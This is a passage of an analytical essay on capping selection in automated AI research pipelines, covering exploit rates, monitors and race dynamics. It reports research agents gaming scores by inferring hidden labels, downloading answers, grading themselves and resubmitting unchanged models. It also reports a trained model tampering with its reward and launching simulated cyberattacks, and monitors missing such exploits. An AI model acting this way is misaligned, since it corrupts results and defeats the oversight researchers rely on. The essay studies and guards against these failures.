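Variety could still help despite these results. The agents typically produced only about three to seven groups of programs per run, so the benchmark compares only runs with low variety. With 100 experiments and at least 25 cells, OpenEvolve tested at most four programs per cell on average, which gave MAP-Elites little chance to help. The overall correlation also combines tasks on which every agent improved by about 0.01 with one on which every agent improved by 0.8 or more, and these differences between tasks could hide a modest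 benefit of variety within each task.

### Where variety pays

Zou and colleagues think the best strategy depends on how common improvements are. They call a task dense if agents found large improvements without changing the code much, and sparse otherwise. A hill-climber does well on dense tasks because its next small change will often help. On sparse tasks it tends to get stuck, since it discards anything that doesn't immediately raise the score. The table gives the average improvement on the nine denser and the nine sparser tasks. It includes AdaptiveSearch, an agent they built to explore more broadly when progress stalls.

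| Agent | Dense tasks | Sparse tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveSearch | 0.345 | 0.071 | 0.208 |
| The AI Scientist, tree search | 0.318 | 0.067 | 0.193 |
| Autoresearch | 0.349 | 0.035 | 0.192 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.239 | 0.062 | 0.151 |

The pattern fits the explanation, but the evidence is thin. About 70 per cent of OpenEvolve's lead over Autoresearch on sparse tasks comes from one image task, on which OpenEvolve's three runs differed widely. The researchers also sorted the tasks using the agents' results, so the division partly reflects what these agents happened to find.

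The distinction helps to reconcile the two studies. The tasks that Si and colleagues chose seem to have been dense at first, since the best of 50 unguided ideas already beat the baseline. On the mathematics task, the best result came in the second round after the first, mostly from fine-tuning the settings of one good idea, much as a hill-climber would. The language-model task still had much room for improvement when two of the three models levelled off, as the human record of 2.1 minutes shows, and new approaches should matter more in that situation.

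The two studies also concern different kinds of narrowing. Autoresearch, a hill-climber, keeps only one program as the starting point for the next idea, but its language model can still propose any change. Training on the score with reinforcement learning narrowed the reference distribution itself, so that 93 per cent of the generator's ideas belonged to two types. Once that distribution has collapsed, drawing more candidates or choosing at random among them cannot bring back the missing ideas.

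AdaptiveSearch is a practical compromise. It begins as a hill-climber, but if the score has hardly improved over the last 50 experiments, it starts up to three branches from its best programs. The first idea in each branch must use a different mechanism, not merely different settings. Zou and colleagues designed it after seeing how the other agents did on the same 18 tasks and based some of its settings on measurements from those runs, so its lead of 0.015 may not carry over to new tasks.

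## Agents that exploit the score on the first attempt

A cap on candidates protects a pipeline only if flawed candidates are rare. In the earlier example, where one script in 1,000 was flawed, the pipeline could draw about 80 scripts before the danger outweighed the benefit. Research agents can produce exploits, which are candidates that get their scores by subverting the measurement instead of doing the task. If a large share of an agent's attempts are exploits, drawing fewer candidates hardly helps.

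Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning on tasks scored by software or another model. This training reinforces whatever scored well, including any exploits the scorer accepted, so selection has shaped the generator before the pipeline draws its first candidate. A single draw has a KL divergence of zero from the reference distribution, but that distribution now contains exploits.

### What a cap achieves at different exploit rates

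Let e be the share of candidates that are exploits. As with the flawed scripts, if exploits always outscore honest candidates and the draws are independent, best-of-n returns an exploit with probability

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

| Exploit rate e | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.02 | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

Capping the search at 10 candidates instead of 100 removes nine-tenths of the risk when e = 0.001, but almost none of it when e = 0.5. To keep the risk below 5 per cent, a pipeline could draw at most 51 candidates at the lowest rate and two at the middle rate. At the highest rate, the risk exceeds 5 per cent with a single candidate.

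The same applies to true value. If, as before, exploits are worth −1 and honest candidates follow the normal model with r = 0.5, the best cap at e = 0.02 is eight candidates. Once e exceeds 0.22, the best cap is one candidate, because the expected loss from exploits that a second would add outweighs the expected gain in quality. At e = 0.5, that single candidate is worth −0.5 on average.

### How training raises the exploit rate

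In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with an AI judge's verdict as the only reward. They studied 14 kinds of empty or formulaic answer that such judges sometimes accept. For each kind, they multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the judge accepted it. They call this product "exposure", and it corresponds to e in the formula.

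Before any of this training, only 19 of the model's 174,760 responses were of these kinds. Even if the judge had accepted all of them, best-of-100 would have returned one only about 1 per cent of the time, so a cap would work well for such a generator. Reinforcement learning also had almost no such responses to reinforce, and the three control runs showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

The researchers then planted such answers in the model's fine-tuning data to raise the starting rate. An exploit took hold in 12 of the 33 main runs that started from these models. The first exploit to take hold was always the one with the highest exposure, but it was the one the judge accepted most often in only six runs. The lowest exposure that led to exploitation was about two accepted answers per 256 responses, or 0.75 per cent. An exploit that started at this level could grow to make up most of the model's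 responses.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares eight responses to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight, each accepted response gets a weight of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)). The weight is 1.9 when q = 0.2 and 0.7 when q = 0.64, so an accepted exploit counts for much more when honest attempts usually fail, as they do on many research tasks.

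The experiment used one small model and known exploits, most of which the researchers had to plant, so it demonstrates a mechanism but provides little evidence of how often research agents exploit their scores. In a post titled *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic researchers describe training a much larger model on 80 production environments that they knew to be exploitable. In simulated evaluations, the model tampered with its reward and carried out unauthorized cyberattacks. OpenAI uses the term reward-seeking for the general tendency of a model to represent its grader and act on what it believes the grader rewards. The Anthropic experiment shows that training can produce this tendency, but the researchers chose the environments for their flaws, so ordinary training may produce less of it.

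### Measured rates on research tasks

In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 17 language models one session on each of 38 tasks. The instructions neither suggested exploiting the score nor forbade it. On tasks that required a specific product, such as a faster program, the models exploited the score in 2.9 per cent of sessions. On open-ended research tasks, where they had more control over the evaluation and the report, the rate was 30.5 per cent. Every model exploited the score on at least three tasks.

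Under the formula, best-of-10 would return an exploit about a quarter of the time at the lower rate and 97 per cent of the time at the higher one, but attempts at the same task may not be independent. Huang and colleagues found that exploitation depended much more on the task than on the model, and on one task every model that attempted it built its own evaluation and graded itself. If agents always exploited 30 per cent of tasks and never exploited the rest, best-of-10 and a single attempt would both return an exploit on 30 per cent of tasks, and a cap would make no difference. A laboratory therefore needs several attempts per task to estimate what a cap would do.

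An agent can also search within a single attempt. Each session allowed up to 40 steps, during which the agent could inspect files and run the visible scorer. In the 51 exploiting sessions where the researchers could identify when the exploit began, the median starting point was 71 per cent of the way through the session. In 27 of these sessions, the exploit followed something the agent had observed, such as exposed labels or a lenient scoring rule.

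Other evaluations suggest that the problem extends beyond these tasks. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR was trying to estimate the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, though METR considers its test unreliable at such lengths. According to OpenAI's system card, as quoted by R&D World, the model sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

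Measured rates can also be too low. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) counts an exploit only if the agent opens material that the designers planted. Every exploit it records is therefore real, but it misses agents that exploit the score in other ways, so it describes its rates as lower bounds.

### Nine agents with a remote scorer

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study in which agents gamed a score despite considerable precautions. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The score runs from 0, for no improvement over the weak model, to 1, for matching a strong model trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days by tuning existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total.

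The researchers removed all the labels from the agents' working environments and calculated scores on a separate server. They also tried to remove exploitable patterns from the data. The agents still gamed the evaluation in four general ways:

- They used accidental regularities in the data that happened to predict the labels.
- They repeatedly selected models that had benefited from lucky random seeds.
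- They used the returned scores to infer some of the hidden labels.
- On coding problems, they found the answers by a route that involved neither the weak model nor the strong one.

The researchers did not predict any of these. When they closed one loophole, the agents found others. The researchers don't report what share of runs involved gaming, so the study provides no value for e.

The agents could submit unlimited predictions, which made gaming worse. The paper reports that capping submissions suppressed gaming only when the cap was as strict as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Under any practical cap, the agents used their submissions more carefully but still gamed the score in the same ways.

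Wen and colleagues say that unlimited submissions essentially turned their test set into a validation set, so 0.97 may overstate what the agents achieved. Some of the improvement was real, since the best method also worked on mathematics and coding data that the agents had not used to develop it. Another top method worked only on mathematics, and a third gained half a point on a production model, which was within the noise. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes later work with such agents on a frontier-scale model.

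### Why screening leaves exploits behind

A pipeline could have an AI monitor read each agent's transcript and reject exploits before selection. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, tested monitors on HackBench, a set of 169 transcripts from Meta's FAIR laboratory, each containing at least one exploit. In 41 of the transcripts, the agents produced the exploits themselves. For the other 128, the researchers had a language model insert an exploit into a real transcript and adjust the later output to match.

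The monitor has to list the commands that make up the exploit. This is difficult because the median transcript has over a million characters and 264 commands, while the median number of exploiting commands is one. Recognising an exploiting command may also require an understanding of how the task should work, because the command can otherwise look like ordinary research. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, found 73 per cent of the exploiting commands on average, and 70 per cent of the commands it flagged were part of the exploit. Its average F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 65 out of 100. The next best monitor scored 61, and the other six scored below 53.

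These figures don't measure how many exploiting runs a screen would catch. Rejecting a run takes only one flag, which may be easier than finding every command. But a screen must also avoid false alarms on honest runs, and HackBench can't measure those because it contains no honest runs. The natural exploits may also be easier to find than most, because Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to search for candidates, and any exploit it missed was left out of the benchmark.

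Even a fairly good screen gives limited protection when selection follows it. Suppose that 30 per cent of candidates are exploits, and that a screen catches three-quarters of them without rejecting any honest candidates. Undetected exploits then make up 7.5 per cent of the original candidates. If the pipeline draws ten candidates and picks the top scorer that passes the screen, it returns an exploit 54 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent without the screen. The screen would have to catch 98 per cent of exploits to bring the 54 per cent down to 5 per cent.

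The monitor's screen becomes part of the proxy score, because a candidate now has to score well and show no exploit that the monitor detects. If developers also train the generator on candidates that pass, they reinforce the exploits that the monitor misses, much as idea generators learned to exploit their AI judges.

### Which limits still help

Running fewer rounds of search cannot remove an exploit that appeared in the first round. Shorter sessions might prevent some exploits, since agents often start them late, but would also leave less time for honest work. Huang and colleagues did not test shorter sessions. Restricting feedback can hinder gaming that needs many returned scores, such as inferring hidden labels, but it does not stop an agent from exploiting an accidental regularity it can find in the data.

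Choosing at random among high scorers, as a quantilizer does, fails because it needs a safe reference distribution. Even choosing at random from all candidates returns an exploit as often as the agent produces one. Rewarding variety helps only if exploits are confined to a few kinds of candidate. In the weak-to-strong study, giving each agent a different research direction kept ideas varied and raised scores faster, but Wen and colleagues report no reduction in gaming.

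Lowering the exploit rate itself is more promising. Li and colleagues give no rates, but in their preliminary experiments agents rarely exploited the score when their instructions explicitly prohibited it, so a prohibition is worth including. Closing loopholes one at a time seems less effective. In two of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, blocking the exploit that had previously taken hold delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 training steps, and then a different one took hold.

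A check outside the agent's control can catch remaining exploits. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, uses the gap between public and held-out scores to judge whether a gain is genuine. The held-out data may have to come from a different source. In the weak-to-strong study, some methods that relied on accidental patterns also did well on test data that the researchers had designed to differ from the training data. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

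With a reliable check, a cap becomes useful again because it limits how many exploits the laboratory has to check. Suppose 30 per cent of candidates are exploits, all of them outscore the honest ones, and the check catches every exploit. A laboratory that works down a ranking of ten candidates will typically reject three and accept the fourth, which is the best of seven honest candidates. With 100 candidates, it will typically take 31 checks to reach the best of 70. In the normal model with r = 0.5, the accepted candidates are worth about 0.7 and 1.2 standard deviations more than an average honest candidate, so the extra half a standard deviation takes 27 more checks.

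## What the limits cost, and who can afford them

A limit on selection loses value when it rules out better candidates than the ones the pipeline ends up with. The size of the loss depends on how much the candidates differ in value. The loss is small if a generator's ideas are about equally good, because the best of 100 is then nearly as good as the best of 1,000. But if a few ideas are worth more than all the others combined, a pipeline that draws fewer ideas will probably miss most of the value.

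### The price of drawing fewer candidates

If the score is perfect and true values are normally distributed, cutting the number of candidates from 1,000 to 100 lowers the winner's expected value from 3.24 to 2.51 standard deviations above average, a loss of about 23 per cent. If values instead follow a power law with exponent 2, where every candidate is worth at least 1 and has a 1/x² chance of being worth more than x, the best of n candidates is worth about 1.77√n on average. That is 56 for 1,000 candidates and 18 for 100, so the same cut divides the winner's expected value by about 3.2.

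The cut loses less when the score is imperfect, because the pipeline would have missed some of that value anyway. In the normal model with r = 0.5, the loss is 0.37 standard deviations instead of 0.73. In the power-law case, the loss depends on whether the score can identify exceptional candidates. Suppose an AI reviewer can tell only whether an idea is in the top 1 per cent, and the pipeline picks at random among the ideas that are, or among all of them if none is. Ideas in the top 1 per cent are worth 20 on average. With 1,000 ideas, the pipeline almost always has at least one of these, so its choice is worth about 20. With 100 ideas, it has one only 63 per cent of the time, and its choice is worth about 13. The cut then divides the value of the chosen idea by only 1.5. But a perfect score would find an idea worth 56 among 1,000, which is 36 more than the coarse score finds, so a better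 reviewer would be worth far more than the extra 900 ideas.

Testing candidates also costs money, so some cap is sensible even if the score is perfect. *An Extreme-Value Model of Concept Testing* (Dahan and Mendelson, 2001) models this trade-off for companies that test several designs for a new product and develop the most profitable. In the model, the best number of tests depends on the cost of a test and on the scale and tail of the profit distribution.

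The number of candidates a company should test depends heavily on the tail of the value distribution. If values have an exponential tail with scale 1, the n-th candidate raises the expected maximum by about 1/n, so if each test costs 0.01, the company should stop at 100. Under the power law, the n-th candidate adds about 0.89/√n, and the company should continue to about 7,900. If the score is so poor that only half of each gain is real, the best numbers fall to 50 and about 2,000, the same as if each test cost twice as much.

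### What fewer workers or hours would have cost AIRA2

Hambardzumyan and colleagues measured this trade-off in AIRA2, the agent system with up to eight parallel workers. They ran it with different numbers of workers, each with its own GPU, and recorded its percentile rank among human competitors in 30 Kaggle competitions. They also tested a version in which eight workers wrote every program without seeing earlier ones, and the system submitted the best. This version is best-of-K, where K is the number of programs the workers finish in the time available.

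| Set-up | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight workers | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Four workers | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| One worker | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Eight workers, best-of-K | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Each figure has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Capping the system at four workers therefore caused no detectable loss after the first few hours. With a cap of one worker, the system lost 12.5 points at 72 hours. Stopping eight workers after one day instead of three led to a loss of 4.2 points.

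Best-of-K levelled off early and gained only 1.2 points over the last two days, so capping the number of independent attempts would have reduced the score only slightly. Forbidding the system to build on earlier programs reduced it much more, by 10.8 points after 72 hours, but building on winners is also how a search accumulates lucky or flawed results.

To predict the effect of other budgets, Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula for the percentile rank P with N workers after t hours:

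P = 100 · g/(g + 1), where g = 0.973 · log(2.631t + 1) · log(4.854N + 1).

The fitted constants match the table only if the logarithms are to base 10, which the paper doesn't specify. Each logarithm grows more and more slowly, so doubling the workers or the hours helps less each time. The outer fraction keeps P below 100. The formula explains 98 per cent of the variation in the results used to fit it.

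The formula predicts a score of 78.0 for eight workers after 72 hours. Halving the time lowers the prediction by 2.5 points, and halving the number of workers lowers it by 3.6, although measured scores did not fall with half the workers. A laboratory could get around a cap on hours by adding workers. With 24 workers, the formula predicts 78.4 after 24 hours, for the same total of 576 GPU-hours. This is an extrapolation, since the researchers tested no more than eight workers. A cap on total GPU-hours would be harder to avoid. With the best division between workers and hours, cutting the total from 576 to 288 lowers the prediction from 78.5 to 75.7.

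*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the general point that what a limit guarantees depends on the quantity it controls. In AIRA2, a cap on hours controls how long the search runs, but not how many programs it tries.

The formula cannot represent over-optimization, because its output always rises with more workers or more time. It fits in AIRA2 because the evaluation protocol kept the score reliable. When agents scored themselves, the system gained nothing between 24 and 72 hours, so stopping after a day would have lost nothing. The same limit therefore sacrifices more progress when the score is more reliable.

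Percentile rank probably overstates how much research value would be lost under a cap. Many winning Kaggle programs are public, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues acknowledge that a longer search may just give the language model more chances to recall one. They also ran AIRA2 on 20 research tasks from another benchmark, where it beat the best published result on 11. A manual audit found problems with five of these. On a set of questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the answers and built a lookup table, which gave it a perfect score. A cap that prevented this would have lowered the score without losing any research.

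### What Anthropic's alignment researchers would have lost

Limits on automated research can also slow work on safety. Anthropic argues that automating alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended, becomes more important as AI begins to build itself, because safety research has to keep pace. In August 2026 it published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which reports a test of how far such automation can go. The paper was originally titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

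The researchers chose ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the data a model processes). For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train it out of a small language model. The agents shared their results, and each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. Each method was tested on three to five benchmarks to see what share of the gap to a perfect result it closed on each. Its score was the geometric mean of those shares, so a method scored zero if it left even one benchmark unimproved.

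The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26 per cent for sycophancy to 96 per cent for reward hacking. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The improvement carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. It also appeared in nearly all comparisons using Petri, an audit in which an AI auditor invents new scenarios to provoke the failure.

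Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. These researchers had up to eight hours per idea and proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human one for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of search. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

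These results suggest that a strict cap would exclude useful methods, but not that every extra method helps. For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods lower on the leaderboard. The table gives their Petri scores, where lower is safer.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
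| Near the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods near the median did almost as well in the audit as the winners, so picking at random from the top half of the leaderboard might have lost little performance. The leaderboard ranks methods by score, not by when the agents found them, so this doesn't show that the agents could have stopped halfway. Chen and colleagues also caution that four methods per failure cannot show whether the gains flatten out. There may be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, the small models may have reached their limit, or the gains may be continuing too slowly to detect.

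When the agents worked on a single benchmark, a cap would have prevented almost no gains that carried over to other benchmarks. In one such run on prompt injection, the winning method closed 71 per cent of the gap on the benchmark that guided the search. On two others, it closed the gap by 2 per cent and widened it by 12 per cent, respectively. In three larger runs on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, the agents trained and scored 453 methods, but the winners made almost no difference on average to results on benchmarks outside the search. Adding benchmarks to the score helped here, whereas a cap would only have saved computing.

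A method can also transfer only partially to other tasks. Anthropic reported that in its earlier experiment, where agents used weak models to supervise strong ones, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding. A laboratory that wanted it for coding would have lost much less from a cap than one would expect from the method's score on the original task.

A limit on what the agents may propose can even raise the score. Chen and colleagues repeated the search for two failures, sycophancy and power seeking, but let the agents train a proposal only if another language model rated it surprising. The best score rose for sycophancy and stayed about the same for power seeking. In the audit, the new method was much safer for power seeking and worse for sycophancy. With one search per failure, this is weak evidence either way.

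Chen and colleagues limit their claims to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and say the results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training. The methods may also damage abilities that nobody measured. Instruction-following, which they did measure, fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for half of them. They say their check can rule out a collapse in capability but cannot show that capability is unchanged.

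### Google DeepMind's objection

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) considers limits on optimization and accepts the intuition that an agent usually has to search harder to find an exploit than to find the behaviour its designers want. Quantilizers and agents that take the first action above a threshold might therefore avoid exploits that nobody would detect. But the paper concludes that such limits would not be worthwhile, because they restrict all of an agent's planning and action, including the harmless parts.

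The objection is a strong one when the score is sound. In the normal model, picking at random from the top tenth gives up nearly half the gain from taking the best of 1,000. The stopping rule from Karwowski and colleagues also often gave up a lot of reward.

A research pipeline can search freely where software checks the result reliably, such as whether a program runs, and limit selection only where the score is weak, such as an AI reviewer's grade. The experiments with one-bit feedback suggest that a well-placed restriction can reduce performance very little. The DeepMind paper bases its conclusion on an expected loss of performance that it did not measure, and says that most of the methods it discusses still need testing in frontier systems.

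DeepMind's paper presents limiting the type of optimization as more promising than limiting the amount. In one example, an agent writes tests for a program and then the program itself. If training rewards the two steps together, the agent may learn to write tests that are easy to pass. Developers can instead reward the test-writing step based on whether an overseer approves of the tests, regardless of how the program later scores. This removes the incentive to plan an exploit across both steps, but the agent can still search hard within each one. A crude version of this method, however, could leave agents unable to plan far ahead.

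*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* similarly notes that a hard constraint can remove an exploit more directly than a general penalty. If a laboratory knows that agents are downloading test answers, blocking the download sacrifices less than halving the search.

### When a limit pays for itself

A laboratory needs no outside pressure to adopt a limit that improves its own research. Suppose it is considering a cap of 80 training scripts instead of 1,000. If one script in 1,000 is flawed, as in the earlier example, the cap raises the winner's expected true value by 1.08 standard deviations. If none is flawed, the cap lowers it by 0.41. The cap is therefore worthwhile if the laboratory thinks there is more than about a 27 per cent chance that flawed scripts occur at this rate.

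A rule against resubmitting an unchanged model is even easier to justify, because it excludes no new methods. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their agents' 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance.

A laboratory has less reason to limit selection pressure if other people bear the harm. Suppose an automated researcher finds a faster way to train models, but the resulting models are occasionally dangerous to the public. A cap that avoids such methods might be good for society as a whole, but the laboratory would see only slower progress. It would therefore need some other reason to adopt the cap, such as regulation, liability or its own principles.

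Even a limit that raises true value may not benefit the laboratory that adopts it if customers, investors and conferences see only the proxy score. In the example with flawed scripts, a laboratory that stops at 80 reports a lower validation accuracy than a rival that draws 1,000, though the first laboratory's script is better on average. That laboratory benefits if it uses the script itself or if buyers test scripts before paying for them, but the cap may lose it money if its income depends on a place on a leaderboard. Competition can also weaken a limit gradually, because a laboratory that falls behind is constantly tempted to tighten a quantilizer's choice in the way that Demski and Garrabrant warn against.

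### Racing against laboratories without limits

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) modelled how competition affects caution. Each team in their model has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. The winner's project then avoids disaster with probability equal to the winner's s. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e measures how much the teams mind losing to each other.

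Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader is ahead by Δ in capability. If the leader chooses safety s, its rival can overtake it only by choosing a level just below s − Δ, which gives the rival an expected payoff of about s − Δ. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The rival therefore stays behind as long as

s ≤ Δ/e.

With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If e = 0.5, it can maintain 0.4, and if e is 0.2 or less, it can maintain full safety. With no lead, a team can't maintain any safety at all, unless the teams don't mind losing.

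A limit on selection that slows research works like s in this model. A limit that improves research differs because it also adds to the team's capability. The model assumes the race has one winner and leaves out much that matters to real laboratories, such as customers who value reliability. It is still a useful guide to which laboratories can accept a limit that slows their research, namely those with a large lead and those whose rivals would do nearly as well by letting them win as by winning themselves.

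AIRA2 gives a rough idea of how far a laboratory with a better language model could limit its search without falling behind. With Gemini 3.1, the system reached a percentile rank of 71.7 after three hours, about the same as it reached in 24 hours with Gemini 3.0. In competitions like these, a laboratory with the newer model could search for one-eighth as long as a rival with the older one and still match it. If both had the same model, a laboratory that limited itself to one worker would reach 56.8 after a day, against 71.8 for a rival with eight.

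A joint limit would remove this disadvantage, since two laboratories that slow down equally keep their relative positions. But each would gain by secretly breaking the agreement while the other kept it, so outsiders would need to be able to check the limit. Total computing is probably easier to verify than whether a pipeline picked its winner at random. Limiting it also restricts laboratories more than limiting hours, which they could get around by adding workers. But total computing does not measure how strongly each pipeline selected on its score, so two laboratories with the same computing budget could still run very different risks of over-optimization.

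A joint cap on computing could also slow safety research more than other research. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of methods because each took about half an hour to train. They think harder alignment failures may appear only when agents work for days, and alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. If they are right, the same cap would leave alignment researchers with far fewer experiments than capability researchers, and an agreement meant to improve safety might have to allow alignment research more computing.
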